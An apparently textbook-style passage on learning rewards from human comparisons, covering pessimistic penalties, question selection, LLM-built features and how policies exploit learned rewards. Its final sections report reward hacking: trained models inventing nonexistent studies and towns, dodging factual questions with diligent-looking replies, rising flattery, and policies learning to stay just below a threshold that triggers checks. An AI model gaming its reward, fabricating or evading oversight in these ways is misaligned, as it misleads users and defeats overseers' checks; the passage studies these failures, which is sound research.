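The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gaps between replies that people compared. Collecting four times as many answers halves the bound. C includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people with strong preferences almost always give the same answer, which reveals little about how strong the preference is.

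The bound doesn't cover directions in which nobody asked a question, such as the trade-off between quiet and smoothness in the carpeted building.

An accurate fit can therefore lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many answers people give. Suppose, for example, that people have compared most replies thousands of times but have compared one poor reply only once, against the best reply, and the poor reply won by chance. No other comparison lowers its estimated reward, so maximum likelihood ranks it first. More comparisons among the other replies won't correct this.

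Their remedy is to be pessimistic about whatever the data cover poorly. The learner scores a policy by

θ̂·(μ(π) − v) − c √( (μ(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(π) − v) ),

where μ(π) is the average of the features of its replies, v is a reference point such as the most common feature vector in the data, and c sets the amount of caution. The matrix Σ is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ, plus a small amount that ensures it has an inverse. The penalty is small if past comparisons varied a lot in the direction from v to μ(π), and large if they hardly varied. The score is the policy's lowest plausible advantage over the reference point, so this is a form of the maximin rule, with an ellipsoid of plausible weights in place of a region with flat sides. The loss of the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the data cover the direction of the best policy.

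The same matrix can be used to choose the next question, by picking the one whose difference vector d has the largest √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d). For the parcel robot after its first three answers, D against C scores highest of the ten pairs, at 3.0, and D against E scores lowest, at 1.0. With an evaluator who never errs, asking about D against C would be a poor choice, because the earlier answers already imply that D beats C, while D against E would settle the choice of policy. The score depends only on which directions the earlier questions covered, not on their answers. The rule makes more sense when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, because even a predictable question then gives some information about how much better one behaviour is than the other.

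Computing the penalty exactly isn't practical when the whole network is being trained. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT gets a similar effect from a penalty on moving away from the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this as part of the standard procedure: the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, a copy of the original model supplies the penalty, and PPO updates the policy. The training signal for a reply is

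r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the original one. With β = 0.005, a reply that has become 100 times as likely loses only 0.023. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift, but it depends on how unusual a reply was for the original model, and not directly on whether anyone has compared similar replies.

### A return to linear programs

Linear programs are being used again where trying out policies is expensive or dangerous. In their September 2026 study of lockdowns, insulin and motorway traffic, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked questions about invented outcomes. They used language models to build the feature list and, in some tests, to answer the questions.

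One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, discard whatever the available data can't measure, and write each remaining feature as a short Python function. For lockdowns, these could include the share of the population in a critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. Building on Kim and colleagues' work, the learner then looks for weights such that

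w·(Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ ε for every answer,

w·(Φ(first) − Φ(second)) = 0 for every tie,

and −1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature,

where Φ is a list of feature totals and ε is 0.0001. The program has no objective, so any weights that satisfy the constraints will do, including weights at the very edge of the consistent set. It also has no slack, so contradictory answers leave it without a solution.

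For each possible question, two further linear programs find the smallest and largest gap in value between the options over all the consistent weights. If one gap is negative and the other positive, the answer is still open, and the learner picks the open question with the widest range. This takes little computation but doesn't always find the most informative question. With the parcel robot's weights non-negative and summing to 1, the gap between E and A ranges from −0.14 to 0.71, and the gap between D and E from −0.60 to 0.19. The learner therefore asks about E and A, although 95% of the consistent weights give the same answer.

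When a language model answered the questions, it read a written description of the goals and compared each pair three times, and the majority decided. The alternative was to give a language model the same description and ask it to write the reward function directly. Some descriptions were of the kind that a careful person might write. Others were more detailed, because a language model had produced them from the code of the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how similarly the true and learned rewards ranked 500 real trajectories, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

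| True reward | Ordinary description: written directly | Ordinary description: comparisons | Detailed description: written directly | Detailed description: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost first | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdowns, simpler reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

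Comparisons helped most where direct writing did badly. The language model seems to have been better at judging outcomes than at turning a description into exact numbers, which is also the usual argument for asking people to compare. But comparisons scored only 0.32 and 0.20 on the more complicated lockdown and traffic rewards, even with the detailed descriptions. With the ordinary description, they did worse than direct writing on the traffic reward.

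The features mattered as much as the answers. In a separate test with 2,000 answers generated by a formula, replacing the designed features with the raw observations reduced the two insulin scores from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The tests with formula answers may overstate how well the method works, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted the formula to the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring. They also didn't train policies on the learned rewards, so the scores show how well those rewards rank existing behaviour but not what a policy would do to maximise them.

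### How policies exploit a learned reward

Researchers still train reward models for language much as they did for InstructGPT. For example, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) added a single-number output to small language models and trained them with the Bradley–Terry loss, in one pass through a fixed set of comparisons. In control tasks, researchers more often choose their questions, usually by how much the models in an ensemble disagree, although Zhou and Biyik offer a less demanding alternative. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs of clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, so the answers concentrate on behaviour that the robot might adopt. The robot also plans its movements to visit promising but uncertain situations. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method generally needed less experience than earlier ones,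 though a program supplied the answers.

However the designer gets the answers, optimisation pushes the policy towards the replies that score highest, including those that score well by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, attributes this to a change in distribution, because the reward model is accurate for the replies in its training data but optimisation produces different ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the learned and true rewards grows predictably with the amount of optimisation, and can appear during the first pass through the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

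Wang and colleagues measured how much of the improvement was real. They used the average score of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality, and those models also supplied the answers for training the smaller ones. They then calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in true quality) / (gain in learned reward).

If the learned reward rises by 2 units and true quality by 1.2, the unsupported share is 40%. They trained policies from two model families, Qwen and Llama, against a reward model from each. The two reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 79.8%, but they led to very different behaviour:

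| Policy | Reward model | Unsupported share | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific replies, so policies trained on it described studies, laws and towns that didn't exist. The Qwen and Llama policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before this training, so most of the habit predates it. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to replies that looked diligent, and its policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither reward model reliably gave higher scores to correct answers. This is the missing-feature problem again, but a neural network has no list of features that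 the designer could check to see that truth is missing.

True quality mostly levelled off, and in the main runs it never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the original model. The policies were small, and the "true quality" scores also came from reward models, although separate language-model judges agreed with those scores on about 86% of pairs.

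Training with Wang and colleagues' reward models didn't make the policies noticeably more likely to accept a wrong answer that the user had suggested. But work cited in *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned visual rewards for robots, predicted that RLHF would increase this kind of flattery, and found an increase when a program picked the highest-scoring of several replies. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues' reward models gave about the same score whether or not a reply followed the wrong suggestion, so following it more often would barely have changed the policies' reward.

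They also tested random checks during training. When a reply was checked, the program replaced the learned reward with the measure of true quality and subtracted a penalty if the learned reward had been much too high. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of replies instead of 2% raised the rate at which judges preferred the policy's replies by about 4 percentage points. Checking only suspicious replies was no more efficient per check than checking at random, and there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a check.
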